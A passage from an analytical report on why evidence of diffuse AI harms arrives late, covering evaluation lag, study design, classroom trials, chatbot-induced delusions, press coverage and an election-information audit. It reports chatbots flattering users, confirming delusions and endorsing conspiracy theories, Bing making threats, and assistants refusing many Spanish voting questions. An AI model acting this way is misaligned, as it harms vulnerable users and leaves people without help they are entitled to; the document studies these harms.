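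Evaluations of AI can be out of date by the time they are published. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 evaluations that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each was 281 days at publication, and 395 days for journal articles. In 35 of the 40, a successor to at least one tested model was already available, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono picked the 40 for variety, so they do not show how common the problem is across the field.

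Retiring a model is worse than replacing it, because nobody outside the company can run the retired model again. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, tracked the 50 most common models across 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42 per cent of cases where a paper named a model, the developer had retired it by publication or planned to within two years. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.5 sixteen months after releasing it, and a third of the papers naming it came out after the withdrawal.

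Developers' own assessments can be late too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that 13 per cent of the social-impact evaluations developers published of their own models came after release. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model did. These later reports tended to be more thorough, but by then a model "may already have proliferated". The sample of late reports is small, so it gives only a rough idea of the delay.

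Researchers also test weaker models than they could. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in more than 12,000 papers with the most capable model available at the time of testing. On an index where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 150, the median paper was about ten points behind, and the gap widened by about four points a year. Most of the testing dates were estimates, though, and among the 746 papers that stated a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

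For diffuse harms, it may not matter much that a study tested a weaker model than the best available, because the public seldom uses the most capable model either. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used its more powerful "thinking" models on any given day, nearly a year after OpenAI released the first of them. A study of an ordinary model may therefore describe what most people were using. But when an abstract draws conclusions about "AI" in general, as Gringras and Salahshoor estimate about half do, a company can dismiss the whole study by pointing to a better model.

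Iacono suggests a way around the problem. Findings about what a model can do, or how often it makes mistakes, go out of date quickly, while findings about people and institutions, such as how much users trust AI or how it changes their work, often last longer. For example, a study showing that flattery makes people more confident in bad plans would apply to any assistant that flatters. Researchers would need only a quick test of whether the current model still flatters, and would not have to repeat the slower study.

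### A slow response and a widening gap

People who expect correction to come too late often say that the gap between AI and its governance is widening. Liu defines governance lag in those words. But it does not follow from the fact that companies change their products faster than institutions respond. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a capability-control gap,

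G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control for the capacity of developers, governments and others to evaluate, monitor and restrain them. The gap widens only if capability grows faster than control. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the formula as shorthand, because nobody has a common scale for the two quantities.

Separately, they compare the time between significant changes to AI systems with the time needed to assess and respond to each change. The response can take longer than the time between changes without the gap widening, because existing restrictions may already cover a change and a company can postpone deployment until new safeguards are ready. A law against deceiving consumers, for example, applies to a new chatbot on the day of its release, even if the regulator last revised its guidance five years earlier.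 They consider lag worrying when companies repeatedly deploy significant changes before anyone can assess or limit the effects.

They also point out that a widening gap may leave an adequate margin of safety, while an unchanging one may already be too large. The same is true in the exposure model. If the correction lag stays at five years for every harm, an assistant with 800 million users still harms millions of people each time. Correction can therefore come too late even if the gap is not widening, as long as the lag is long compared with the time a harm takes to become very large or irreversible.

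Showing that the gap is widening requires measuring it more than once. Liu proposes timing how long effects take to become visible, how long institutions take to respond to verified effects, and how long support takes to reach the people affected. These times can mislead if reporting is patchy, because a regulator may deal promptly with the few cases it sees and miss the rest. Liu notes that no widely adopted public system yet collects data even on how long the effects of embodied AI take to become visible, so the claim that the gap is widening there remains a conjecture.

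### What each side would reject

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to counting users. They argue that diffusion depends on how long people use AI and for what purposes, and most uses are mundane. If only one user in 100 asks an assistant for the kind of advice that can do harm, and the rate of 1 in 1,000 applies only to those users, the three-year toll falls from 1 million to 10,000.

They would also expect the harm rate, h, to fall as users learn and companies fix faults. If h halved every year while the number of users doubled, the two would cancel out, and a three-year lag would harm 300,000 people. Alexander and his colleagues would expect h to rise, because they think people will rely on AI more heavily as it becomes more capable. They would also doubt the levelling-off, since people can come to rely on AI more after the number of users stops growing. If h doubled every year along with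 the number of users, the same lag would harm 4.5 million. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for conversations about self-harm lie between these two cases, since the rate of failure fell while the number of failures grew.

The fixed lag is just as open to dispute. If people learn about harms from experience, a fast-growing product produces victims sooner, and institutions notice sooner. Suppose they notice after 100,000 people have been harmed and then need two years to decide and repair. With yearly doubling, they notice after nine months instead of a year, and the total harmed falls from 1 million to about 830,000. Seven eighths of that harm occurs after they notice, so quicker detection does not help much unless the decision speeds up too.

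Alexander and his colleagues would reject a different assumption in the model, that correction always comes. They expect "exactly one chance" with the most dangerous systems. Under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, each harm can make the next one worse, so separate harms can't simply be added up.

Learning by doing also fails for harms that take years to appear. If a product causes an illness that appears only after five years, doubling the number of users does not reveal it sooner. If the product in the example, with its limit of 800 million users, caused such an illness, it would already have harmed 2.6 million people by the time the first patients fell ill, and most of those harmed would not yet know it.

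## Detecting a small, widespread harm and proving its cause

A diffuse harm usually first appears as a slightly worse average or a slightly higher rate. Before an institution can act on it, researchers have to show that the difference is not due to chance and that the AI product caused it. Studying large numbers of people can rule out chance, but proving the cause requires a good comparison group, which AI is making harder to find.

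### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two equal groups, give one group an AI product, and later compare the groups' average scores on a test or questionnaire. The averages would differ a little even if the product did nothing, because people differ. Researchers therefore express the effect as δ, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores normally spread.

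By convention, a study should raise a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect, and catch a real effect at least 80 per cent of the time. With n people in each group, luck typically shifts the difference between the averages by about √(2/n) standard deviations. To satisfy both conventions, δ has to be 2.8 times as large as that (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent). Solving for n gives

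n ≈ 16/δ².

| Effect (δ) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 |

An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is tiny for one person: it would move someone from the middle of the range to about the 48th percentile. But if a product with 100 million users lowered everyone's score by that much, the number of users at least two standard deviations below the old average would rise from about 2.28 million to 2.56 million.

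A study with 400 people in each group would detect this effect only about one time in ten, and only when chance made it look nearly three times its true size. A small study that finds no harm is therefore poor evidence that a product is safe, and one that does find harm probably exaggerates it.

Rare outcomes need far larger studies. Suppose an illness strikes one person in 10,000 each year, and a product raises that risk by a fifth, to 1.2 in 10,000. The equivalent formula multiplies 16 by the average of the two risks and divides by the square of the difference between them:

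n ≈ 16 × 0.00011 / 0.00002² = 4.4 million.

With about 4.4 million people in each group, researchers would expect 440 cases without the product and 528 with it. With 100,000 in each group, they would expect 10 and 12, a difference they could not distinguish from chance.

Harm to a minority of users is also hard to see in an average. If a product lowers scores by 0.5 standard deviations for a tenth of its users and does nothing to the rest, the average effect is 0.05. To detect the harm, researchers would need 64 people in each group if they knew in advance who was vulnerable, and 6,400 if they did not.

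### Why AI is harder to study than a drug

People's reasons for using an AI product can produce a difference between users and non-users that the product did not cause. Researchers call this confounding. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. Lonely people have a 20 per cent risk of depression, and the others have a 5 per cent risk. Sixty per cent of the lonely use an AI companion heavily, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Even if the companion has no effect, 10 per cent of heavy users will be depressed, compared with about 7 per cent of everyone else.

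If a study's result is wrong because the people it compares differ in other ways, studying a million people would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Researchers can adjust for a difference such as loneliness if they have measured it, but not for traits that nobody recorded.

Random assignment removes confounding, but it needs a control group that does not use the product. If everyone in the treatment group and 80 per cent of the control group use an assistant, the measured effect shrinks to a fifth of the true one. The study then needs 25 times as many people, or 160,000 in each group to detect a true effect of 0.05. More than a billion people use assistants, so this problem is realistic. Those who still avoid them may well be older, poorer or warier than users, so comparing the two groups could also mislead.

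Some effects also reach people through others. A teenager who gives up a social network for a trial still has friends who use it, so the trial measures the effect of one person leaving and provides little evidence about what would happen if the network did not exist.

Research on social media has had this problem for years. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. Summaries of the research usually give the trials more weight and often conclude that the worries are overstated, which is premature if the harm spreads between people or the trials are small. Arvind Narayanan, a leading proponent of the normal-technology view, co-wrote the paper and so shares this concern. *Informing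 Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, a review of five years of studies, concludes that weak methods still prevent robust causal claims.

Official statistics often leave out what AI changes, so they do not fill the gap. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving the goods while workers still pick and pack them. Employment figures would record the same people in the same jobs, although their tasks, pace and hours may all have changed. Collecting the same figures from more workers would not reveal these changes.

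### Orben and Matias on slow science

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025), the psychologist Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who leads Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argue that scientific research on digital products is now too slow to hold companies to account. They begin with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A London coroner attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content" while scientists were still debating whether and how digital technologies cause harm.

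A University of Cambridge press release describes a cycle in which technology companies underfund safety research, leaving it to independent scientists who lack money and data. Good causal evidence therefore arrives late or not at all, which makes it harder for governments to regulate and leaves companies with even less reason to pay for research. Matias says some executives have allegedly refused to commit substantial resources to safety without causal evidence, which they also decline to fund.

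Companies have obstructed research before. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that tobacco and asbestos companies hid and obscured evidence about their products for decades, and predicts similar behaviour over social media, search engines and AI.

Even well-funded researchers would struggle with products that change every day or week and adapt to each user. Two people in the same treatment group may in effect be using different products. (A model can also disappear before a study of it comes out, as the figures on retired models showed.)

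Orben and Matias recommend testing remedies while the evidence of harm is still coming in. Scientists and designers now often have to prove that a product causes harm before they may test a fix. Under their proposal for "minimum viable evidence", a panel of experts or members of the public would set a lower threshold for starting such tests, and lower it further for a company that obstructs research or hides its own safety testing. They also want public registries of harms and ranked lists of products, similar to the lists that encourage chemical companies to develop safer substances.

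A looser threshold for statistical significance saves time but produces more false alarms. Suppose researchers investigate 1,000 product features, of which 100 are harmful, with studies that catch 80 per cent of real harms. At the usual two-sided 5 per cent threshold, they catch 80 harmful features and wrongly flag about 22 harmless ones. At a 20 per cent threshold, each study needs only 3,600 people per group instead of 6,400 to detect a small effect of 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers still catch 80 harmful features, but they wrongly flag 90 harmless ones.

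Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what an accusation triggers. Orben and Matias want it to trigger a trial of a remedy, such as a redesigned feature, so a false alarm would result in a wasted experiment. If it triggered a ban, more than half the bans would be mistakes.

### The evidence on AI in education

Schools keep records, test their students regularly and can assign whole classes to a new tool, so education should be one of the easier places to measure how AI affects people. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review of research relevant to American schools. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their repository, about 3 per cent, provided strong evidence of cause and effect.

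Of the 868 papers added in the update, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which compare similar groups without random assignment. A language model did the preliminary screening, Stanford researchers read 97 papers, and 32 met their standard. The model may have wrongly discarded some good studies, but most of the papers did not include a causal test.

The 52 papers suggest that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand new material than those who use it to produce their work, though neither use helps consistently. There is much less evidence on lasting effects. Some American studies found that gains lasted three days to a week, but none established whether they last longer. An earlier edition by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) noted that many experiments took place in constrained conditions, such as a single 20-minute session.

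Walker and colleagues also found that students often enjoy learning with AI more without learning more. If AI slightly damages someone's learning, that person may therefore be the least likely to complain.

Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies, and all 39 on AI in education report substantial benefits. Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* that Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious errors, including impossible statistics and references to papers that do not exist. One of the underlying studies compared nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor and AI against students who had no study sessions.

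O'Neill also found that two thirds of the journals' calls for papers on the subject specifically invited research on AI's benefits. Pooling studies reduces the effect of luck, but it cannot correct for unpublished failures. The 14 papers have been cited more than 3,000 times in total. Another error-prone synthesis, a meta-analysis in a Nature journal, was retracted after two Norwegian scholars complained, almost a year after it was published.

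### Three trials of AI in the classroom

Recent trials in schools appear to have produced conflicting results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classes used Google's Gemini for about half of their lessons over eight weeks, and their students' scores rose 0.258 standard deviations more than scores in the other classes.

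*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a study of remedial mathematics in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. The researchers randomly chose grades in each school to practise on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a year, about as much as other research predicts for Khan Academy without the AI. In a third trial, which Walker and colleagues describe, giving teachers a support chatbot lowered achievement among the students of weaker teachers.

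The first two results are less contradictory than they look. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Sierra Leone, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.027 to 0.488 and so includes the Tennessee result. The interval is wide because the researchers assigned whole classes. Classmates share a teacher and a room, so 37 of them provide much less information than 37 unrelated students. Judging by the interval's width, the trial was roughly as precise as one that assigned 290 students individually. With the same loss of precision, a trial by class would need nearly 40,000 students in each group to detect an effect of 0.05.

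The comparison groups also differed. Sierra Leone is short of qualified teachers, while many of the Tennessee control classes used other mathematics software. A tutor could easily add much more in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee.

Both products changed while the researchers were studying them. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial. Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically in January 2026, during the second year in Tennessee. The Google team chose not to keep the model on one version because ordinary classes also get whatever version is current. A study of harm that did the same would show what happens to people who use a company's assistant over a period, but not which version caused any harm.

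The Tennessee data also show how little people can use a product they have. The median student sent Khanmigo no message on two thirds of the days they practised, so the trial could not have revealed much about heavy use, harmful or not. Oreopoulos and Low knew this only because an agreement with Khan Academy gave them its message records.

An average benefit can also hide harm to some people. In Sierra Leone, the benefit was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation increase in a student's starting level. If that relationship is linear, students who started 1.3 standard deviations below average gained nothing, and those further behind did worse than they would have without Gemini. The trial was too small to settle whether that happened.

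Where no control group remains, researchers can sometimes compare tasks instead of people. Walker and colleagues describe a study of an online mathematics platform by Rismanchian and others. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, students began spending less time on text practice problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. The same students did both kinds of problem, so differences between people cannot explain the result. The method will work less well as chatbots get better at reading graphs.

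### What companies can see in their own data

A company can study its users in weeks, because it already has their conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, and published the results in *Who's in Charge?* in January 2026. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors did not. The team looked for signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements taken from the AI, or with actions at odds with their own values.

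A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion about being watched. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this.

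The sample is large enough that chance is a minor concern, but the ratings are open to question. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe would count as agreement.

The conversations sometimes show harm in progress. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said they regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, for example by ending relationships, and most of them still believed the theories. These cases are better evidence than a survey because the advice clearly came before the action. But they don't show what these people would have done without Claude, particularly as users typically sought the validation themselves. The conversations also don't record the regret of users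 who never return to mention it.

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had left feedback. The rise was sharpest after May 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers do not attribute the rise to those models, because different users may have started leaving feedback, or people may have come to trust AI more. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, so user ratings would be a poor way for a company to find the problem.

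OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of users in mental distress cover a single point in time, so they cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the distress. OpenAI's comparison of models comes closer to testing a cause. Clinicians rated replies to difficult mental health conversations and found 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. This is good evidence that changing the model changes the replies, even though the clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The comparison did not measure how the replies affected users.

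Companies could also test whether an AI feature causes a rare illness. If OpenAI withheld a new feature from a random one per cent of its 1.2 billion weekly users for a year, it would have a control group of 12 million people, far more than the 4.4 million needed to detect a one-fifth rise in such an illness. But OpenAI holds the conversations and health services hold the records of hospital admissions, so a study would have to link the two, which would put users' privacy at risk. It would also measure only the new feature's effect, since both groups would still have ChatGPT.

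### What people post in public

Researchers outside the companies can read what users say about AI. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, covering January 2025 to June 2026. A Google language model picked out 575,000 about harm from AI and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 narrower ones. Most of the team worked at Google.

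The researchers found complaints that expert lists of AI risks overlook, including grief over the loss of an AI companion, the subject of about 8,500 posts. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested, then retired it permanently in February 2026, and the posts surged again. The change was visible within days, while databases of AI incidents, which depend largely on press reports, are usually slower.

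The timing is fairly strong evidence of cause. A company made a sudden change on a known date, people reacted almost at once, and the same thing happened again six months later. Few other explanations would fit both dates. But timing only helps when a harm quickly follows a change with a known date. A gradual loss of skill or trust has no such date, and neither does a fault that was present from the start.

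The post counts are much less reliable than the spikes. The researchers checked the filter by hand on 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected, and found that 35 of the accepted posts and one of the rejected posts concerned harm from AI. The filter rejected about 5 million posts in total, so if that error rate holds, it missed around 100,000 relevant ones, though a single mistake in a sample of 50 is a weak basis for any estimate.

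Reddit's users are younger, better educated, and more often male and American than the public. More than 70 per cent of the posts concern harm to the writer, and harms to society, such as the concentration of power, seldom appear. Rowe and colleagues present the method as a way to decide what to investigate, and do not claim that it measures how common a harm is.

Public posts also miss harms that the victims cannot see. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* points out that people may not know they are paying a higher price or getting worse service, because they do not know how the same technology treats others. If an assistant steers a woman to a more expensive insurance policy without her knowing, she has no reason to post about it. Finding that harm requires collecting the offers made to many customers and comparing them.

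## Journalism and public pressure

Journalists can publish a story long before researchers can prove that a product caused a harm. They need people willing to describe what happened, some evidence such as saved conversations, and a company to question. One article can also bring together victims who would otherwise never hear of each other. The imaginary assistant described earlier seriously harms one user in 10,000. If a million users read an article about the harm, and each knows 150 other users, about 100 readers will be victims and about 15,000 will know one. Some of them will write to the reporter, who can then describe a pattern in a second article and ask officials and the company what they intend to do.

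### How chatbot delusions became news

On 4 May 2025, *Rolling Stone* published a story about a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis". A 27-year-old teacher had started the thread because her partner believed that ChatGPT gave him "the answers to the universe". According to the passage that Mind Matters quotes, the replies were full of similar stories. Tangermann repeated the report in *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* for the technology site Futurism.

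Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (June 2025) describes a man who became homeless while ChatGPT fed him conspiracy theories about spy groups. It also describes a woman with schizophrenia who stopped taking her medication after the chatbot, according to her sister, told her she did not have the illness. Futurism received more accounts while reporting the story, and the article asked readers for others. OpenAI replied with a short statement that it had built in safeguards and was still improving them.

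*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. It also gives most of the dates for events inside OpenAI. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of how chatbots behave towards deluded users, cites the two official responses.

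| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | A Danish psychiatrist warns that chatbots could feed delusions |
| March 2025 | Users send OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, puzzling emails about their conversations; OpenAI updates GPT-4o late in the month |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases another update and withdraws it within days for excessive flattery |
| May–June 2025 | *Rolling Stone* and Futurism publish their stories |
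| August 2025 | OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and releases GPT-5, which pushes back against delusions |
| September 2025 | A US Senate committee holds a hearing on harm from chatbots |
| October 2025 | OpenAI releases an update meant to recognise distressed users better |
| November 2025 | The *New York Times* publishes its investigation |
| December 2025 | US attorneys general warn technology companies about "delusional" outputs |

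Psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard became worried after trying chatbots himself, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. PsyPost reports that there were no verified cases when he published his warning, so he illustrated it with imagined ones. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes received disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the *New York Times* that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

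Users and their families noticed the cases first. In March, more than a month before the *Rolling Stone* story, Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, but OpenAI did not see how common the problem was. Its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

It is hard to say how much the press sped up the repair. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI pieced the problem together from a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the April episode, and users' accounts online and in emails. The company might have changed the model without press coverage. Reporters clearly added a public record of the cases and of what OpenAI had known, which gave legislators something to ask about.

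OpenAI released GPT-5 about four months after the late-March update, but it did not retire GPT-4o for good until February 2026, nearly eleven months after the update. Even that is very quick compared with the response to smoking, though it isn't certain that the harm had fallen substantially. OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania dates from after the release of GPT-5, and the company published no earlier figure for comparison.

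Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts collected by the Human Line Project, a support group. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions. Of the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. This timing is consistent with GPT-4o's flattery causing the harm and later models causing less, but the group collected accounts only from August 2025 to early February 2026, so people whose trouble began late had less time to report it. Morrin and colleagues also mention growing use of chatbots and a memory feature that OpenAI introduced in April. They make no claim about cause or about how common such harm is.

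This case suited journalism better than most diffuse harms do. Most of the people involved used one company's product, their relatives were desperate to talk, and the saved conversations were shocking to read.

### Why attention fades

Public interest in a problem often fades while the problem remains. The economist Anthony Downs explained this as an "issue-attention cycle" in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972). At first, experts worry about a problem and the public ignores it. Then a crisis alarms people, and they become enthusiastic about solving it. In the third stage, they realise what a solution would cost. The political scientist Matthew Cahn, summarising Downs, places the loss of support at this stage. Interest then gradually declines, and the problem enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals.

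Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course if it hurt only a minority, came from arrangements that benefit most people or a powerful few, and was not exciting in itself. Most diffuse harms from AI meet all three conditions. A flattering assistant, for example, harms a small share of its users, while the rest enjoy it and the company earns money from it.

The third stage is visible in the ChatGPT case. Some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and felt that they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. That month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Within three months it had become obvious to the company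 that making the chatbot less agreeable also made it less appealing to some users, though neither Altman's statement nor Turley's shows that OpenAI undid its repairs.

An earlier scandal had faded without anyone fixing the weakness behind it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, made threats and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say the developers evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns. Two years later, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could still weaken in long conversations. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist whose laboratory tested GPT-5, praised its advice but found that it missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges.

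*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's idea and found that government activity peaked when public concern was highest or immediately after. Governments do respond to public concern, but they have to act quickly. If concern lasts a year and a statute takes three, legislators will vote on it after the pressure has gone. A permanent body or a reporting duty created near the peak is more useful than a promise, because it can keep working after press coverage fades.

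Reporters have kept covering chatbot delusions, partly because of lawsuits. But in September 2026, Morrin and colleagues still had to rely on a support group's web form because no surveillance data were available.

### What news and incident databases miss

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, stores the full text of Futurism's June 2025 article under a single incident, in which chatbots allegedly reinforced the delusions of "several reported users". Anyone counting incidents would therefore count the cases of several people in different places as one.

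AI incident databases draw heavily on news reports, so they usually miss harms that reporters overlook. Suppose an AI assistant causes 1,000 severe crises and 100,000 milder harms. If reporters cover one crisis in 100 and one milder harm in 100,000, a database built from their stories will hold ten crises and one milder harm. Crises will make up 91 per cent of its records but only about 1 per cent of actual cases.

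The trend can also mislead. If newspapers lose interest in the subject and cover half as many cases, the count will halve even if just as many people are suffering. A regulator who relied on the count could mistake a decline in public interest, the fourth stage of Downs's cycle, for evidence that the harm had been corrected.

Researchers also depend on press reports. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which examines how safely language models respond to deluded users, draws its table of cases from journalism, medical case reports and legal filings. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) says that the scale of "AI psychosis" remains unclear and that understanding of it still comes largely from cases in the media and individual case reports.

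Much of the reporting on delusions relied on friends and relatives. Among the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, the share mentioning social isolation was 54 percentage points higher for those by friends and relatives than for first-hand ones. One reason may be that people in a delusion do not recognise it. Morrin and colleagues add that friends and relatives may report the more severe or conspicuous cases.

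Slow changes, such as a gradual loss of skill, rarely become news stories because reporters have no obvious victim to write about. A voter who missed a registration deadline because of a chatbot's wrong answer would have suffered a definite loss, but might blame their own memory instead of the chatbot.

### An audit of voting answers

Testing the product directly can reveal such errors without waiting for someone to be harmed. Innovating for the Public Good, a US non-profit, commissioned a test of seven AI products before the November 2026 midterm elections. The contractor, Dewey Digital, took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

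Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or outdated on some fact. More worryingly, 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or trying to vote on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

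The 13.9 per cent is an average over products, so it is a poor guide to the errors the average voter met. If each product supplied a seventh of the answers, the other four must have been wrong about 7 per cent of the time. Someone who used only ChatGPT would have met fewer errors than the average, and someone who used only Claude many more. Gardner's announcement does not give the size of the October sample, so the precision of these rates is unclear. The study also included questions based on attacks on Democratic candidates but no equivalent set about Republicans, though that does not affect the answers about how to vote.

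Besides giving Spanish speakers wrong answers, the products refused, failed or gave no answer on 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. A chatbot that often refuses to answer can have a low error rate and still leave voters without help.

It is less clear whether voters would have done better without AI. Gardner argues that systems that can't get simple facts right should not provide them. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it matters what people would use instead, since few will spend hours in a county clerk's office. Velez would have recommended an ordinary internet search a year earlier, but said that AI tools were becoming more accurate. To find out, researchers would have to give the same questions to voters using ordinary search and compare the errors.

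The companies had already taken their own steps. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now included voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials. Gardner published six days later, so some of the October answers may predate the change. Richardson's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* describes similar data in Google's search and Gemini products.

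Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported in April that two Claude models had searched the web for 92 and 95 per cent of more than 600 midterm questions. The test measured whether Claude looked for current information, but a model can search and still give a wrong answer. Anthropic also promised a banner on Claude.ai directing voters to a non-partisan information service. People using Claude through another company's app would not see the banner, and an audit that recorded only the text of Claude's answers would not capture it.

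Other tests that year also found problems, but their figures are hard to compare. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, while Gardner found a clear factual error in 5.1 per cent of answers to all questions. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

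These studies used different questions and standards, so nobody can combine them to tell whether chatbots are improving. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring so that the public and policymakers can understand how AI affects politics. Repeating the same test would also reveal errors that return after an election, when few reporters are looking.

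### Whether AI weakens the press

Chatbots rely on newspapers whose readers they may be taking. In the election audit, answers averaged about ten citations. Local and regional news outlets supplied 17 per cent of all citations and national outlets 10.8 per cent, so an average answer cited nearly three news items. When the question concerned an attack on a candidate, the share from local news rose to 31 per cent. If local newspapers close, chatbots will have fewer good sources for the claims that most need checking.

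A newspaper earns little from being cited in an AI answer unless readers click through to its site. Suppose a newspaper gets 40 per cent of its online visits from search engines, and AI answers remove a third of those. It would lose about 13 per cent of its online visits and roughly the same share of any revenue that depends on them. A newspaper that was barely breaking even would have to cut staff, and investigations that take months and may produce nothing are easy to cut. Subscription revenue would reduce the damage, so small local papers with few online subscribers are more vulnerable than the *New York Times*.

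According to *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), recent evidence suggests that visits to trusted news sites have fallen significantly as chatbots have spread. The size and cause of this decline are less certain than its direction. The two trends may have separate causes, since news sites also compete with social media and video for people's time. Whatever the cause, chatbots make the loss worse when they don't credit the outlets they draw on. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was the worst of the four at crediting its sources.

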